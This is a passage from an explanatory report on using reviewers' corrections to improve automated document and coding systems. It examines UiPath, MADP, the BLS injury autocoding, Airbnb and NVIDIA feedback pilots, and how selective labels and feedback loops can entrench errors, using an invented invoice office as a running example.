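UiPath's Communications Mining, which sorts incoming messages by subject, keeps the reviewer's work separate from training. According to UiPath's *Human-in-the-loop validation*, when the model's confidence is below the threshold, a software robot creates a task for a person, who confirms or corrects the message's labels. The robot immediately uses those labels to continue with the case. It also tags the message as an exception, with a type such as "No Prediction" (an example from UiPath's *Tag an exception*).

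A model trainer later reviews the tagged messages and relabels them, and the new labels may go into a future round of training. The reviewer's own answer doesn't change the model. UiPath's stated reasons for this are to keep the training data consistent, protect it from incomplete or biased labels and avoid disturbing the live system. A trainer who looks at many exceptions together can also notice that several have the same cause, such as an outdated supplier record.

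UiPath's *Maintaining a model in production* recommends maintaining the model regularly. It advises trainers to watch a score that measures how closely the training data resembles the full set of messages. If the score drops, it recommends labelling more messages that represent current business, for example from the last three or six months.

UiPath's document product works similarly. According to UiPath's *Retrain extractors*, the person in charge of training sees the model's value, the reviewer's value and the matching text on the page, and can then use the document for training, mark it for further labelling or exclude it. Microsoft's *Continuously improve your model (preview)* also requires somebody to label the collected documents before retraining. UiPath's process leaves out documents whose review task lasted more than seven days. Many of those may have been waiting for a goods receipt,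 which no model could supply, but some could be the hardest pages to read.

The main drawback of this design is delay. Suppose a supplier redesigns its form and the trainer needs a month to respond. During that month, the software misreads all 20 of the supplier's invoices and sends each one to a reviewer. At $2 each, the reviews cost $40. If reviewers miss one in five of the errors, those four cost another $160, at $40 each. Waiting a month costs about $200, which may be acceptable for one supplier but not for fifty. The trainer also needs to know why the reviewer made each change, and the reason won't be on the page if it came from a phone call to the supplier.

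### MADP writes corrections into prompts

MADP, the system built by Gosmar and Zenezini, acts on corrections without retraining the model. When a reviewer corrects a field, MADP stores the old and new values with the field name, document type and supplier. It then describes the pattern behind the error and adds examples and instructions to its prompts. Corrections to the meaning of a value go to the component that extracts values. Corrections of layout errors, such as a table read in the wrong order, go to the component that converts pages into text.

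MADP also applies the correction to similar documents still in the queue, which Gosmar and Zenezini call feedback inheritance. If the 20 redesigned invoices arrived together, correcting one could fix the other 19 before anyone paid them, and the office would avoid most of the $200 cost of waiting.

A bad correction would spread just as fast. If a reviewer's workaround put a wrong value on all 20 invoices and they all went through, the errors would cost $800. Gosmar and Zenezini describe saving each version of a prompt, but not an approval step before a new version takes effect. They also don't define how similar a waiting document must be to the corrected one for the new prompt to apply. Their staffing estimate for 100,000 invoices a year includes two full-time jobs for overseeing the system and refining prompts, so people might catch some bad corrections. A safer version would apply a new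 prompt to the waiting documents but still send them to a reviewer until somebody had approved the prompt.

The published results don't show how much the rewritten prompts help. Of the 955 documents, 926 stayed in the pipeline, but that count doesn't measure accuracy. The staffing estimate also uses an observed review rate of 15 percent, which would mean people reviewed roughly 140 of the documents.

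Gosmar and Zenezini measured accuracy on 100 documents, five from each of 20 combinations of supplier and document type. The system got 92.5 percent right with automatic checks alone and 98.5 percent with human corrections. The second figure includes errors that people fixed themselves, so the six-point gain could come entirely from those fixes rather than from improvements to the system. A better test would be to collect corrections for a month, freeze the prompts, and compare the old and new versions on fresh documents without reviewers.

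The system also makes more mistakes on new suppliers until it has collected enough feedback. Gosmar and Zenezini recommend starting with a lot of human review and reducing it as accuracy improves.

### Recording the reason and finding the fault

Somebody has to work out what a correction means, whether the change takes effect in seconds or months. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, describe a method that grew out of correcting a company's live system. Their public demonstration uses an invented program that matches people with cat breeds. One owner wants a large, fluffy, affectionate cat but has an allergy. The program suggests a Persian, which fits the preferences, and the reviewer changes this to a Siberian, which is marked as suitable for the allergy in the example's data.

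From the corrected answer alone, the program could learn only to recommend a Siberian to this owner. Castle and Rubeck therefore ask reviewers to explain why the right answer is better than the tempting wrong one. Here, the reviewer would explain that the program must rule out breeds because of the allergy before it ranks the rest by preference. For the chairs, the reviewer might write "extra $400 approved for weekend delivery, this order only".

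The next step is to find the faulty component, which is easier if the system reads documents and makes decisions in separate components. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks confidentiality agreements against a company's policies. One rule flags an agreement if it protects spoken information without requiring written confirmation. A language model answers factual questions about the contract, such as whether it covers spoken information, and an ordinary logic program applies the rule to the answers.

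Malik and colleagues describe three corrections that called for different responses:

| What reviewers found | What they did | A similar case with the chairs |
|---|---|---|
| A question asked whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", which added an unintended condition | Reworded the question | The software reads the price from the wrong line, so the office changes the reading instructions |
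| The answers were right, but the rule combined them too broadly | Simplified the rule and tested it on several kinds of clause | The $100 limit is too strict for large orders, so the office changes the limit |
| The rule worked, but the clause needed no action in that contract | Recorded an exception and left the rule alone | The buyer accepts the extra $400 once, so the office approves only that invoice |

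In each case, reviewers made the narrowest change that solved the problem. The same on-screen correction, approving an invoice with a $400 price difference, could require any of the three responses. A system given only the final value can't determine which response is right.

PolicyGuard's standard test for a new rule can miss rules that are too broad. The researchers rewrite an acceptable passage so that it breaks the policy, then check that the system flags it. A rule that flagged everything, including acceptable passages, would pass this test, and the overly broad rule in the second case caused that kind of false alarm. An office should test each rule on at least one invoice that it should flag and one that it should not.

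### Approval and replay

In Castle and Rubeck's method, a correction is only evidence until an authorised person approves it. That person first checks whether the written rules already cover the case. If they do, the program has broken a good rule, and a coding agent repairs the program. If a rule is missing or wrong, the person approves a new one and the written rules change. Castle and Rubeck call the first case single-loop learning and the second double-loop learning, terms they take from the management theorist Chris Argyris. The separate approval step stops the agent from rewriting a rule to match its own mistake. The system in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) also leaves approval to experts, and it stores each learned rule with its test results.

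Replay means running past cases through the changed system to see whether it still handles them correctly. Castle and Rubeck keep every approved correction in an archive that records who approved it and why. They select some of the corrected cases as a regression set and rerun it after every change.

Each result goes through three checks. First, a program tests whether the answer solves the immediate problem, and the Persian passes because it fits the owner's preferences. The program then compares important fields with the approved answer, and the Persian fails. Finally, a person or a capable model judges whether the answer follows the written rules, which can reveal mistakes in fields the program doesn't compare.

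In a trial with GPT-5.4-mini, 8 of 14 candidate cases exposed a missing or mistaken rule. Castle and Rubeck then compared three ways to build a program from those lessons, using 21 cases that the coding agent had never seen:

| What the agent worked from | Approved cases passed | Unseen cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| The original rules and all the approved cases | 8 of 8 | 14 of 21 |
| The revised rules, with a new program | 8 of 8 | 17 of 21 |
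| The revised rules, with the existing program updated after each case | 8 of 8 | 16 of 21 |

The differences between 14, 16 and 17 could be due to chance, since each method had only one run with one model. The more informative result is that all three programs passed every case they had learned from but failed four to seven of the unseen ones. In a separate run, the agent was given a complete set of rules at the start, and its program passed all 21. An office that already knows its rules should write them down rather than rely on software to infer them from corrections.

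Replay is harder with language models because the same input can produce different answers. When Malik and colleagues repeated each decision ten times, PolicyGuard gave the same answer every time for 97 percent of decisions. When they asked GPT-4.1 directly whether each contract complied, it was right 76.1 percent of the time on a single run, but on all ten runs for only 69.1 percent of decisions. An office that runs each case once before a change and once after it could mistake this variation for an effect of the change.

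*Chronicle* (2026) avoids some of this variation by recording what the models and tools returned when a failure occurred. A test then runs new code at selected steps and uses the recorded answers for the rest. Six failures replayed entirely from recordings each gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. This helps test a repair to the code around a model, but a recorded answer can't show how the model would read the page with a new prompt.

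The office should therefore also run the new version on a fixed set of real documents. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set of important cases and past failures, rerun whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. Past failures alone aren't enough, because a change can make the system fail on invoices it used to process correctly. The office also needs a gold set of ordinary and difficult cases whose correct answers experts have established independently. It should use this set only for testing.

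UiPath says most customers don't need a separate evaluation set. Its software scores each new model on a random fifth of the training data. But that fifth changes as the data grow, and UiPath acknowledges that scores aren't directly comparable over time. If accuracy rises from 94 to 96 percent, the new model may be better, or the latest test documents may be easier. Scoring both versions on the same gold set would show whether the new model is better.

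### Gradual release and rollback

A change that passes these tests can still fail on live documents. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends using a new prompt for only 5 to 10 percent of cases at first, monitoring the results for 24 to 48 hours and reversing the change if they get worse.

A two-day trial on 10 percent of invoices would reveal a serious fault, such as a field that is suddenly always empty, but it is too short for an office of this size to measure accuracy. The invented office receives about 670 invoices in two days, so the trial would cover about 67. About four of those would be wrong at the usual error rate, and about eight if the change doubled it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Somebody would also have to check all 67 invoices to find the errors.

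The office could learn more by running both versions on every invoice while using only the old version's results. A person would then check the invoices where the results differ. This would miss errors that both versions make, but the change didn't cause those.

If a problem appears after release, the office needs an earlier version to return to. In Communications Mining, every round of labelling creates a new model version, but UiPath doesn't automatically keep the old ones. Someone has to publish a version to save it, and can tag it as "Live" or "Staging". According to UiPath's *Model rollback*, returning to a saved version also restores the labels used to train it. This removes all labels added after that version, good and bad, although the software first backs up the current trained version. Nobody can add labels during the rollback.

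Restoring the old version prevents new errors but leaves the existing ones in the ledger. If the office used a faulty prompt for three days, it may have processed about 1,000 invoices with it. Rechecking them all would cost $2,000. If the office had recorded which prompt version was used for each invoice, and knew that the fault affected only a supplier that sends 20 invoices a month, it would have to recheck only about two.

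## Does learning from exceptions make the system more reliable?

If errors fall after an office uses its reviewers' corrections to improve its software, the cause may be a newer model, cleaner scans or better clerks rather than the corrections. MADP's reported gain could come entirely from people fixing errors by hand.

Four questions help to judge a claim of improvement:

- Did anyone compare the changed system with an unchanged one on the same cases?
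- Did anyone check straight-through cases, or only those that people had corrected or complained about?
- Did the gain last when the documents or rules changed?
- Did the people who built the system also evaluate it?

The longest public record comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which began letting software code its injury reports in 2014.

### Injury codes and the 1,000-case gold set

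When the project began, BLS was collecting about 300,000 descriptions of workplace injuries a year. Each one needs codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event that caused it and the source, meaning the object or substance that did the harm. Some also need a code for a secondary source. There are about 800 codes for occupation and 1,400 for source. Alexander Measure, the BLS economist who led the work, estimated in *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* that the first round of coding took 25,000 hours a year, or about five minutes per case.

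Measure's first test treated the codes that BLS had originally assigned as the right answers. This favoured the software, which had learned from codes produced by the same process, because repeating that process's mistakes could count as correct.

BLS then built a better standard, which Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, describes. Staff picked 1,000 cases at random from the 2011 survey, hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions. The experts coded the cases from scratch without discussing them. Specialists in the national office then settled the disagreements, and the result became the gold set. Measure kept these cases out of the training data and compared three sets of codes with the experts' final answers:

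| Code | Manual process | Older model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | – | 85.0% |

The manual process included automatic consistency checks and reviews by state and national staff, but the neural network still made 39 percent fewer errors on average.

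Any two of the regional experts agreed on only 70.4 percent of codes. Some descriptions have no single obvious answer, such as "firefighter/paramedic" when the official list has separate codes for the two jobs. If each expert matched the final answer 84 percent of the time and two experts rarely made the same mistake, they would agree about 70 percent of the time (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.70). The network averaged 82 percent across the six codes, so on this rough estimate it was nearly as good as one expert working alone.

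This is strong evidence that the software could code injuries better than the existing process, but it is little evidence about whether learning from exceptions helps. Both models learned from the same 1.3 million past cases, so the network's advantage over the older model came from its design, not from extra corrections. Rare codes also remained difficult. On a 0-to-100 measure that gives every code equal weight, the network scored 44.4 for events and the manual process scored 32.2.

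### The search for a threshold

BLS used the gold set to decide which codes to leave to people. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how it tried every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, using the software's code when its probability was above the threshold and the human code otherwise. The best threshold was the one at which the resulting codes matched the experts' codes most often.

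This search ignores the cost of people's time, which is like setting the cost of a review to zero in the cost rule for invoices. The software then keeps a code whenever it is more likely than a person to be right. An office that also counted the cost of review would accept somewhat less certain codes.

The search has one clear advantage over the clinical study by Chatrath and colleagues, who assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time. BLS had real human codes for the cases on which the software was unsure, so it could account for cases that were hard for both people and the software. But if BLS chose a threshold and measured its accuracy on the same 1,000 cases, part of the result would be luck. Measure also recommended moving slowly and holding back a sample of cases to reassess the system continually.

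### Coverage from 2014 to 2024

BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the coverage for each code in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII). The last column here is a simple average of the other six.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Source | Secondary source | Event | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
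| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 51% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% | 68% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% | 81% |

The early growth came from BLS gradually giving the software more kinds of code to assign and, in 2018, switching to neural networks. Coverage of the nature of injury rose from 70 to 94 percent that year.

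In 2020 the software began receiving cases of COVID-19, a disease that was not in its training data. According to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, and average coverage fell by 19 points. BLS then added COVID-19 cases to the training data, and the software assigned about 92 percent of all codes for 2021 and 2022.

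That recovery fits the pattern an office would hope to see, in which people handle an unfamiliar kind of case until they have coded enough examples for the software to take over. But in 2021 BLS also introduced a new type of language model and began collecting details of injuries that led only to restricted duties or a job transfer. The published figures don't show how much of the recovery came from the COVID-19 examples and how much came from the new model. Some of the recovery also needed no learning, because coverage would have risen as soon as BLS stopped sending every COVID-19 case to a person.

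The drop in 2023 is easier to explain. BLS adopted a new classification of injuries and converted its old training data to the new codes, but some old codes had no clear equivalent, so the converted data contained known flaws. Average coverage of the five injury codes fell from 94 to 80 percent between 2022 and 2023, while coverage of occupation codes, which belong to a separate classification, rose from 83 to 89 percent. A general problem with the software would probably have affected occupation codes too.

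Coverage rose again, by three points in one year, after BLS added cases from 2023 to the training data. BLS's *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* reports an average of 84 percent during the 2024 collection. The rise is modest, but it is the best sign in the record that newly coded cases help the software.

### Coverage is not accuracy

An organisation can raise coverage without improving its software by lowering its threshold and letting more errors through. BLS did the opposite in 2020, when it accepted lower coverage to avoid unreliable decisions by the software about a new disease.

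Higher coverage can also make the records more accurate. The network matched the experts on 69.8 percent of event codes, compared with 52.4 percent for the manual process. If those averages applied to 1,000 codes that BLS moved from people to the network, errors would fall from 476 to 302. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the network takes over the codes it is most confident about, and people may also find many of those easy.

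BLS has to keep checking accuracy to know which way it went. Boon, Tomson and colleagues (2024), in *NLP in Practice*, describe two safeguards. Staff review all the software's predictions, and BLS tests each model on a gold set before using it. The automatic codes are not straight-through cases by the definitions used here, because a person looks at them afterwards. That review doesn't measure accuracy, because the reviewers can see the code the software assigned and some will accept wrong codes, as the people in the emissions study did.

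BLS does not appear to have published the results of its later gold-set tests. The supporting statement describes the rise in coverage from 81 to 84 percent as an improvement in "performance" and still links to Measure's 2017 paper. The 2011 cases can't show whether the system has become more reliable, because none involves COVID-19 and the experts coded them under the old classification. BLS may well have a newer gold set, and publishing the system's accuracy on it for each code would fill the largest gap in the evidence.

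Automation may also have improved the data indirectly. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said that staff now had more time to contact companies and review coded results.

### Two other government coding systems

Another BLS system sorts entries from handwritten diaries of household spending into categories. Before 2024, clerks typed and coded about 30,000 entries for each month of data and misclassified 11.8 percent of them. BLS's *Autocoding open-ended text into item codes in the Consumer Expenditure Diary Survey* (2026) reports that software has since made coding more than 70 percent faster and cut the cost of digitising the diaries by 13 percent. It found no increase in misclassifications, so the codes are about as reliable as before.

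The Census Bureau has a closer example of learning from exceptions. Its older software coded people's answers about their jobs and industries when it was confident, and clerks coded the rest. In *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*, Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) trained a replacement on the answers that clerks coded in 2024, plus some cases from 2023 and others the researchers call "problematic". The share of people for whom the software could assign both codes rose from 28 to 52 percent, which spares clerks about 500,000 cases a year.

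Beckhusen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.82 because it gives an error rate of about 6 percent, the most the Census Bureau allows its clerks. The result supports the claim that the software can do more work at a standard the Bureau already accepts. It doesn't show how much the clerks' codes contributed, because the system also changed from word lists and simple statistics to a language model. Beckhusen and colleagues advise watching how often clerks refer cases onwards, since more referrals could cancel the savings.

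### Airbnb's pilot

Airbnb used feedback from customer support staff to retrain the software that suggests replies to customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 human support agents handled more than 5,000 cases. The software found help documents that might be relevant and drafted two replies. The agent chose the better reply, said whether they would use it and why, rated the documents and named any missing information.

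This feedback went into the next round of training. Airbnb's previous method, in which people labelled old conversations in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, took three months to produce an update. The new one took weeks. Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of the system:

| Measure | Before retraining | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
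| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Top 8 documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Correct replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Match between the model's sources and people's | 9.7% | 11.2% | 13.4% |

This study is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because the middle column shows the effect of offline labels alone. Correct replies rose by 3.1 points in total, and offline labels accounted for 1.7 of those. More than half the gain therefore came from retraining on human labels of any kind, and live feedback added the other 1.4 points. Agents also adopted the retrained system's suggestions 4.5 percent more often than the old system's.

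The live version had an advantage in the test. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the first 90 percent of the live feedback and tested all three versions on the last 10 percent. Testing on later cases is good practice, but the same agents labelled both parts using the same screens, so the live version had learned their habits as well as the task. A test set labelled by other people would have been fairer to the offline version.

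#### Filtering and mixing the feedback

Some of the feedback contradicted what the agents did. An agent might mark a document as irrelevant and then follow the policy in that document when replying. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to remove doubtful examples, which cut the data for finding and ranking documents by 14.3 percent and the data for writing replies by 34.5 percent. The system found 70.8 percent of the relevant documents with the filter and 67.0 percent without it. The match between sources rose from 11.2 to 13.1 percent, while the share of correct replies stayed at 88.0 percent.

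The results for unfiltered live feedback are identical to those for offline labels, to three decimal places, on both document measures and on the match between sources. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of figures may have been copied into the wrong table. If the figures are correct, live feedback had no advantage in finding documents until somebody cleaned it.

The kind of feedback mattered too. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only on replies that agents clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the match between sources fell from 12.3 to 10.9 percent. Training only on preferred replies that agents had also adopted improved both measures from their starting values, raising the match to 13.7 percent and helpfulness to 0.718. An agent can prefer a reply because it reads well, but using it with a customer is a stronger sign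 that it is right.

Zhao and colleagues also found that training on a mixture of old and new feedback, rather than on new feedback alone, improved the relevance of the top eight documents by 8 percent on older cases and 4 percent on recent ones. A model trained only on new examples can get worse at handling older cases, which would explain the first gain. The gain on recent cases suggests that the old examples were still useful for current work. An invoice office therefore has a reason to keep last year's labelled invoices in the training data when a supplier changes its form, except those that show the abandoned layout.

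Stronger models improved less with live feedback. The helpfulness score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.373 to 0.636, while a 70-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 0.632 to 0.644. Current models are much better than any in the study, so the same feedback might now add less.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was short and covered only English. They also warn that agents could tire of giving feedback. During the pilot, each agent annotated about 11 cases a day and was as productive as colleagues who annotated none.

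### NVIDIA's complaints

NVIDIA runs an assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as holidays, benefits and company policy. A component called a router sends each question to one of seven specialised sources, and another component rewrites the question to make searching easier. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (*Adaptive Data Flywheel*, 2025) collected the answers that employees marked with a thumbs-down in the first three months and looked for causes they could fix.

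Shukla and colleagues attributed 26 of the 495 complaints, or 5 percent, to the router. In one case, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the source for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. After examining 250 of the complaints, they estimated that bad rewriting caused another 16. They put the remaining 453 in a category called "other". Even if the fixes had worked perfectly, they would have dealt with fewer than one in eleven complaints.

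| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Router accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Router response time | 0.26 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Rewriting accuracy | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Rewriting response time | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The new router was faster and cheaper because its model was about a tenth of the size, but it was no more accurate. Without training, the small model chose the right source only 14 percent of the time, and training on the examples raised its accuracy to the large model's level.

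The 96 percent may not mean much either. The training and test examples were 729 original cases and 32 corrected ones. Employees had given a thumbs-up to exactly 729 answers, so the original cases were probably those answers, labelled with the old router's own choices. If so, the old router would be scored as right on 729 of the 761 cases, or 96 percent, even if some of those choices were wrong.

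The evidence for the improvement in rewriting comes from very few real mistakes. Shukla and colleagues found ten, chose four and had a large language model produce 5,000 similar examples. They used 80 percent of these for training and 10 percent for the final test, so the test contained about 500 invented questions based on the same four mistakes as the training data. The gain of 3.7 percentage points is about 18 questions, which could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it shows only that the model learned to handle variations on four known errors. A fall in the complaint rate after release would have been better evidence.

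The study is more useful as a warning about how much work feedback takes to interpret. A language model acting as a judge flagged 140 routing decisions as wrong, but only 32 of them were. Retraining the router on all 140 flags would have meant training it on 108 false alarms. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected errors at a rate of 77 percent, but by their own counts, 77 percent is the share of its flags that were false alarms.

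### From help desks to documents

These results transfer only partly to invoices. Much of Airbnb's gain came from finding the right help document, whereas invoice software already has the invoice. Also, asking which reply an agent prefers makes sense for customer questions, which can have several good answers, but not for an invoice total, which has only one correct value.

The feedback also covers different cases. Airbnb's agents saw suggestions before customers did, so they could rate both good and bad ones. An invoice office gets corrections only for the exceptions, so it gets no feedback on the 150 errors that go straight through.

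NVIDIA's feedback is more like a supplier's complaint. The assistant received about 2,000 questions a week, so the 495 complaints amount to less than 2 percent of the questions asked in three months. The employee who asked about vacation in Canada was told that the assistant didn't have enough information, an obvious failure. But an employee who got the wrong number of days might have believed it and never complained.

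A supplier sends the same invoice form every month, so a correction to one invoice can apply directly to the next. Support questions vary more, so a correction may help with only a few of them. The injury reports are closer to invoices because each one needs codes from a fixed list. But two experts often disagree about an injury code, which rarely happens when two clerks read a clearly printed total.

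### The three records compared

| Question | BLS | Airbnb | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a comparison? | Yes for the choice of model, but not for the yearly retraining | Yes, with the old system and with offline labels | Yes, with the old models, but on weak test sets |
| Did anyone check cases that nobody had flagged? | Yes, in a random sample from 2011 | Yes, because agents gave feedback during ordinary cases | Only answers that employees chose to rate |
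| Did the gains last? | Coverage recovered fully from the 2020 drop but only slightly from the 2023 one by the 2024 collection, and accuracy over time is unknown | Unknown, because the pilot was short | Unknown |
| Who did the evaluation? | BLS | Airbnb | NVIDIA, using tools that it sells |

Every organisation evaluated its own system, but this is less worrying at BLS than elsewhere because its experts worked without seeing the earlier codes, it has no product to sell, and Measure published results that reflected badly on the agency's own manual process. Airbnb's comparison with offline labels is the most direct test of whether feedback from daily work adds anything, and it found a small gain over a short period. NVIDIA showed that it could make its system cheaper without an obvious loss, but not that it could make it more reliable.

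### Performance on newer cases

A system can also score worse on current work than on old data. The French statistics office, Insee, uses a model to assign activity codes to newly registered companies and has people code the cases the model is unsure about. Insee's *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model* reports 89 percent accuracy on historical data, but 80 percent on newer data coded by hand. Insee attributes the drop to changes in the data, as new kinds of business appear and old ones evolve. If the newer cases were mainly ones the model had found difficult, that would also explain part of the drop.

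Either way, the error rate on the newer cases was nearly twice as high, at 20 percent compared with 11. An office that tested its software only on old invoices would miss a decline like this. Insee's remedy is retraining. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dai and colleagues in which unchanged models lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on news questions within a few years. Invoices change more slowly than the news, so an office might be able to wait longer between updates. Retraining can also do harm, but testing each update is a better response than avoiding updates.

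Insee later had to retrain its model for a new industry classification, much as BLS did for injuries. According to the *NACE Rév. 2.1 update*, Insee used language models to help relabel its old records and tested them on 27,000 cases that people had coded. This test directly measures how well the conversion worked, which BLS's coverage figures can't do.

### A test for one office

The invented office could test whether its system is learning by keeping an unchanged copy of the January version. In July it would run that copy and the current version on the same 2,000 invoices, picked at random from everything that arrived, so that most would be straight-through cases. As in the trial of a new release, a person would check only the invoices on which the two versions disagree. Suppose there are 80, which cost $160 to check.

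If the July version is right on 50 of the 80, the January version on 20 and neither on the other 10, the updated version makes 30 fewer errors, too large a difference to attribute to chance. A result of 38 against 32 could easily be chance. Because both versions read the same invoices, cleaner scans or an easier month can't explain the difference. If the office had also switched models during the half-year, it would have to include in the test a version of the new model trained without the corrections.

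To see whether exceptions are more useful for training than other invoices, the office could train another version on the same number of invoices, picked at random and labelled by the same clerks. If that version did just as well, the improvement came from having more labelled invoices, and the office could pick future training examples at random instead of relying on exceptions.

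## When does learning from exceptions entrench errors?

Learning from exceptions entrenches an error when the software's wrong answer is recorded as correct and the office then trains the software on those records. The next version learns the mistake, and a test based on the same records counts it as a success. The size of the problem depends on which invoices become training data and who or what labeled them.

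### Wrong labels in the invented office

Each month, 240 of the office's 10,000 final records are wrong. Reviewers approved 90 of these, and nobody looked at the other 150. All 240 contain the value the model first produced.

| Training data | Labels | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Share the model first misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All final records | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% | 6% |
| Exceptions only | 1,500 | 90 | 6% | 30% |
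| Only invoices that reviewers corrected | 360 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Only 2.4 percent of the labels in the full set of records are wrong, but 150 of those 240 wrong labels repeat errors that the model made with high confidence. Training only on exceptions leaves out those 150, but 6 percent of the remaining labels are wrong, and misread invoices are five times as common as in the mailbox. A model trained on the exceptions may therefore treat ruined scans and odd layouts as typical. The 360 corrections are all assumed to be correct, but they include no cases where the model was right, so a model trained only on them might learn to change correct answers.

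The records are even less reliable for testing. On the straight-through route, every record is a copy of the software's output, so the software appears to make no errors. Across all invoices, it appears to misread 360 when it actually misreads 600. Suppose the office tries a new model that reads everything perfectly. On the 8,500 straight-through invoices, the new model's output differs from the 150 wrong records, so it scores 98.2 percent, while the old model scores 100 percent. If the office released only versions that scored at least as well as the current one, it would reject the perfect model.

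An average of 2.4 percent also hides clusters. For the supplier whose layout the model finds hard, 40 of the 100 labels are wrong.

### Right answers the office never sees

The office learns the right answer for an invoice only when somebody checks it, and staff mostly check invoices on which the software's confidence is low. Researchers call this selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates something narrower than intended. For invoices, it learns what is right when the earlier system's confidence was low, which may differ from what is right in general.

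Statisticians often correct an uneven sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. If one supplier's invoices have a 10 percent chance of review, each reviewed invoice counts ten times. This works only if every kind of document has some chance of review. A form that always gets a confidence score of 0.99 is never reviewed, so the sample contains no examples of it to weight.

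De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova suggest filling such gaps with experts' decisions where experts nearly always decide the same way. They tested this on calls to the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its scoring tool. Only an investigation could reveal whether a child later had to leave home. They labeled a call low-risk if workers had less than a 5 percent chance of investigating it. In a version of the data altered so that workers' confident refusals to investigate were always right, a model trained only on investigated families did badly on the others, but a test restricted to investigated families didn't reveal this. On the real data, adding the low-risk labels made no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were seldom that sure a call needed no investigation.

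This remedy works poorly in the invoice office. At the hotline, trained people made the decision that left the answer unknown, so their decision was evidence about the family. In the office, the answer stays unknown when the software is confident, so filling the gap with the decision-maker's judgement would mean accepting all 8,500 of the software's values, including the 150 wrong ones.

Hospital data can contain a similar assumption. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes studies that record patients without a test result as not having the disease. Doctors test women less often than men for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women and lead to still fewer diagnoses.

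An office makes the same mistake if it trains its confidence score on past corrections and counts uncorrected invoices as correct. The supplier with the hard layout then has 100 invoices and no corrections, the best possible record. The new score would be even higher for that supplier's invoices, making them even less likely to reach a reviewer.

### The model's own answers as labels

Training on final records also feeds the model's answers back to it. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when this makes a bias grow. In their example, photographs of healthcare workers don't show whether each person is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds have the label "nurse". A model that always gives the more likely answer will label every new photograph "nurse", and once those labels join the training data, the share of nurses rises above two-thirds. A model that labels two-thirds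 of the new photographs "nurse" would keep the share steady, but it would be wrong more often.

Invoices often leave much doubt about the account code but seldom about the printed total. If two-thirds of the bills for printer paper belong to the sales department but nothing on them identifies the department, the software may code them all to sales.

By the same reasoning, a model that learns the most common label for a given form will drop a repeated misreading only if people correct more than half of the wrong values. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors on a redesigned form would teach the model to read it. But if the form's scores are high enough for its invoices to skip review, people correct none of them and the mistake stays. Adding a random audit of 200 of the 8,500 invoices would correct only about 2 percent, which is still far too few. The halfway point is only a rough guide,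 because a real model may also learn the right reading from other suppliers' invoices.

#### When the bias stays bounded

Taori and Hashimoto prove that feedback does not always run away. Suppose each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. Let *δ* be the most by which a newly trained model exaggerates the bias in its training data, on average. If *δ* doesn't grow as the data accumulate, the total growth in bias can never exceed

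((*m* + *k*)/*m*) *δ*,

however many rounds follow. If people label half the new examples, the limit is 2*δ*. If they label a fifth, it is 5*δ*.

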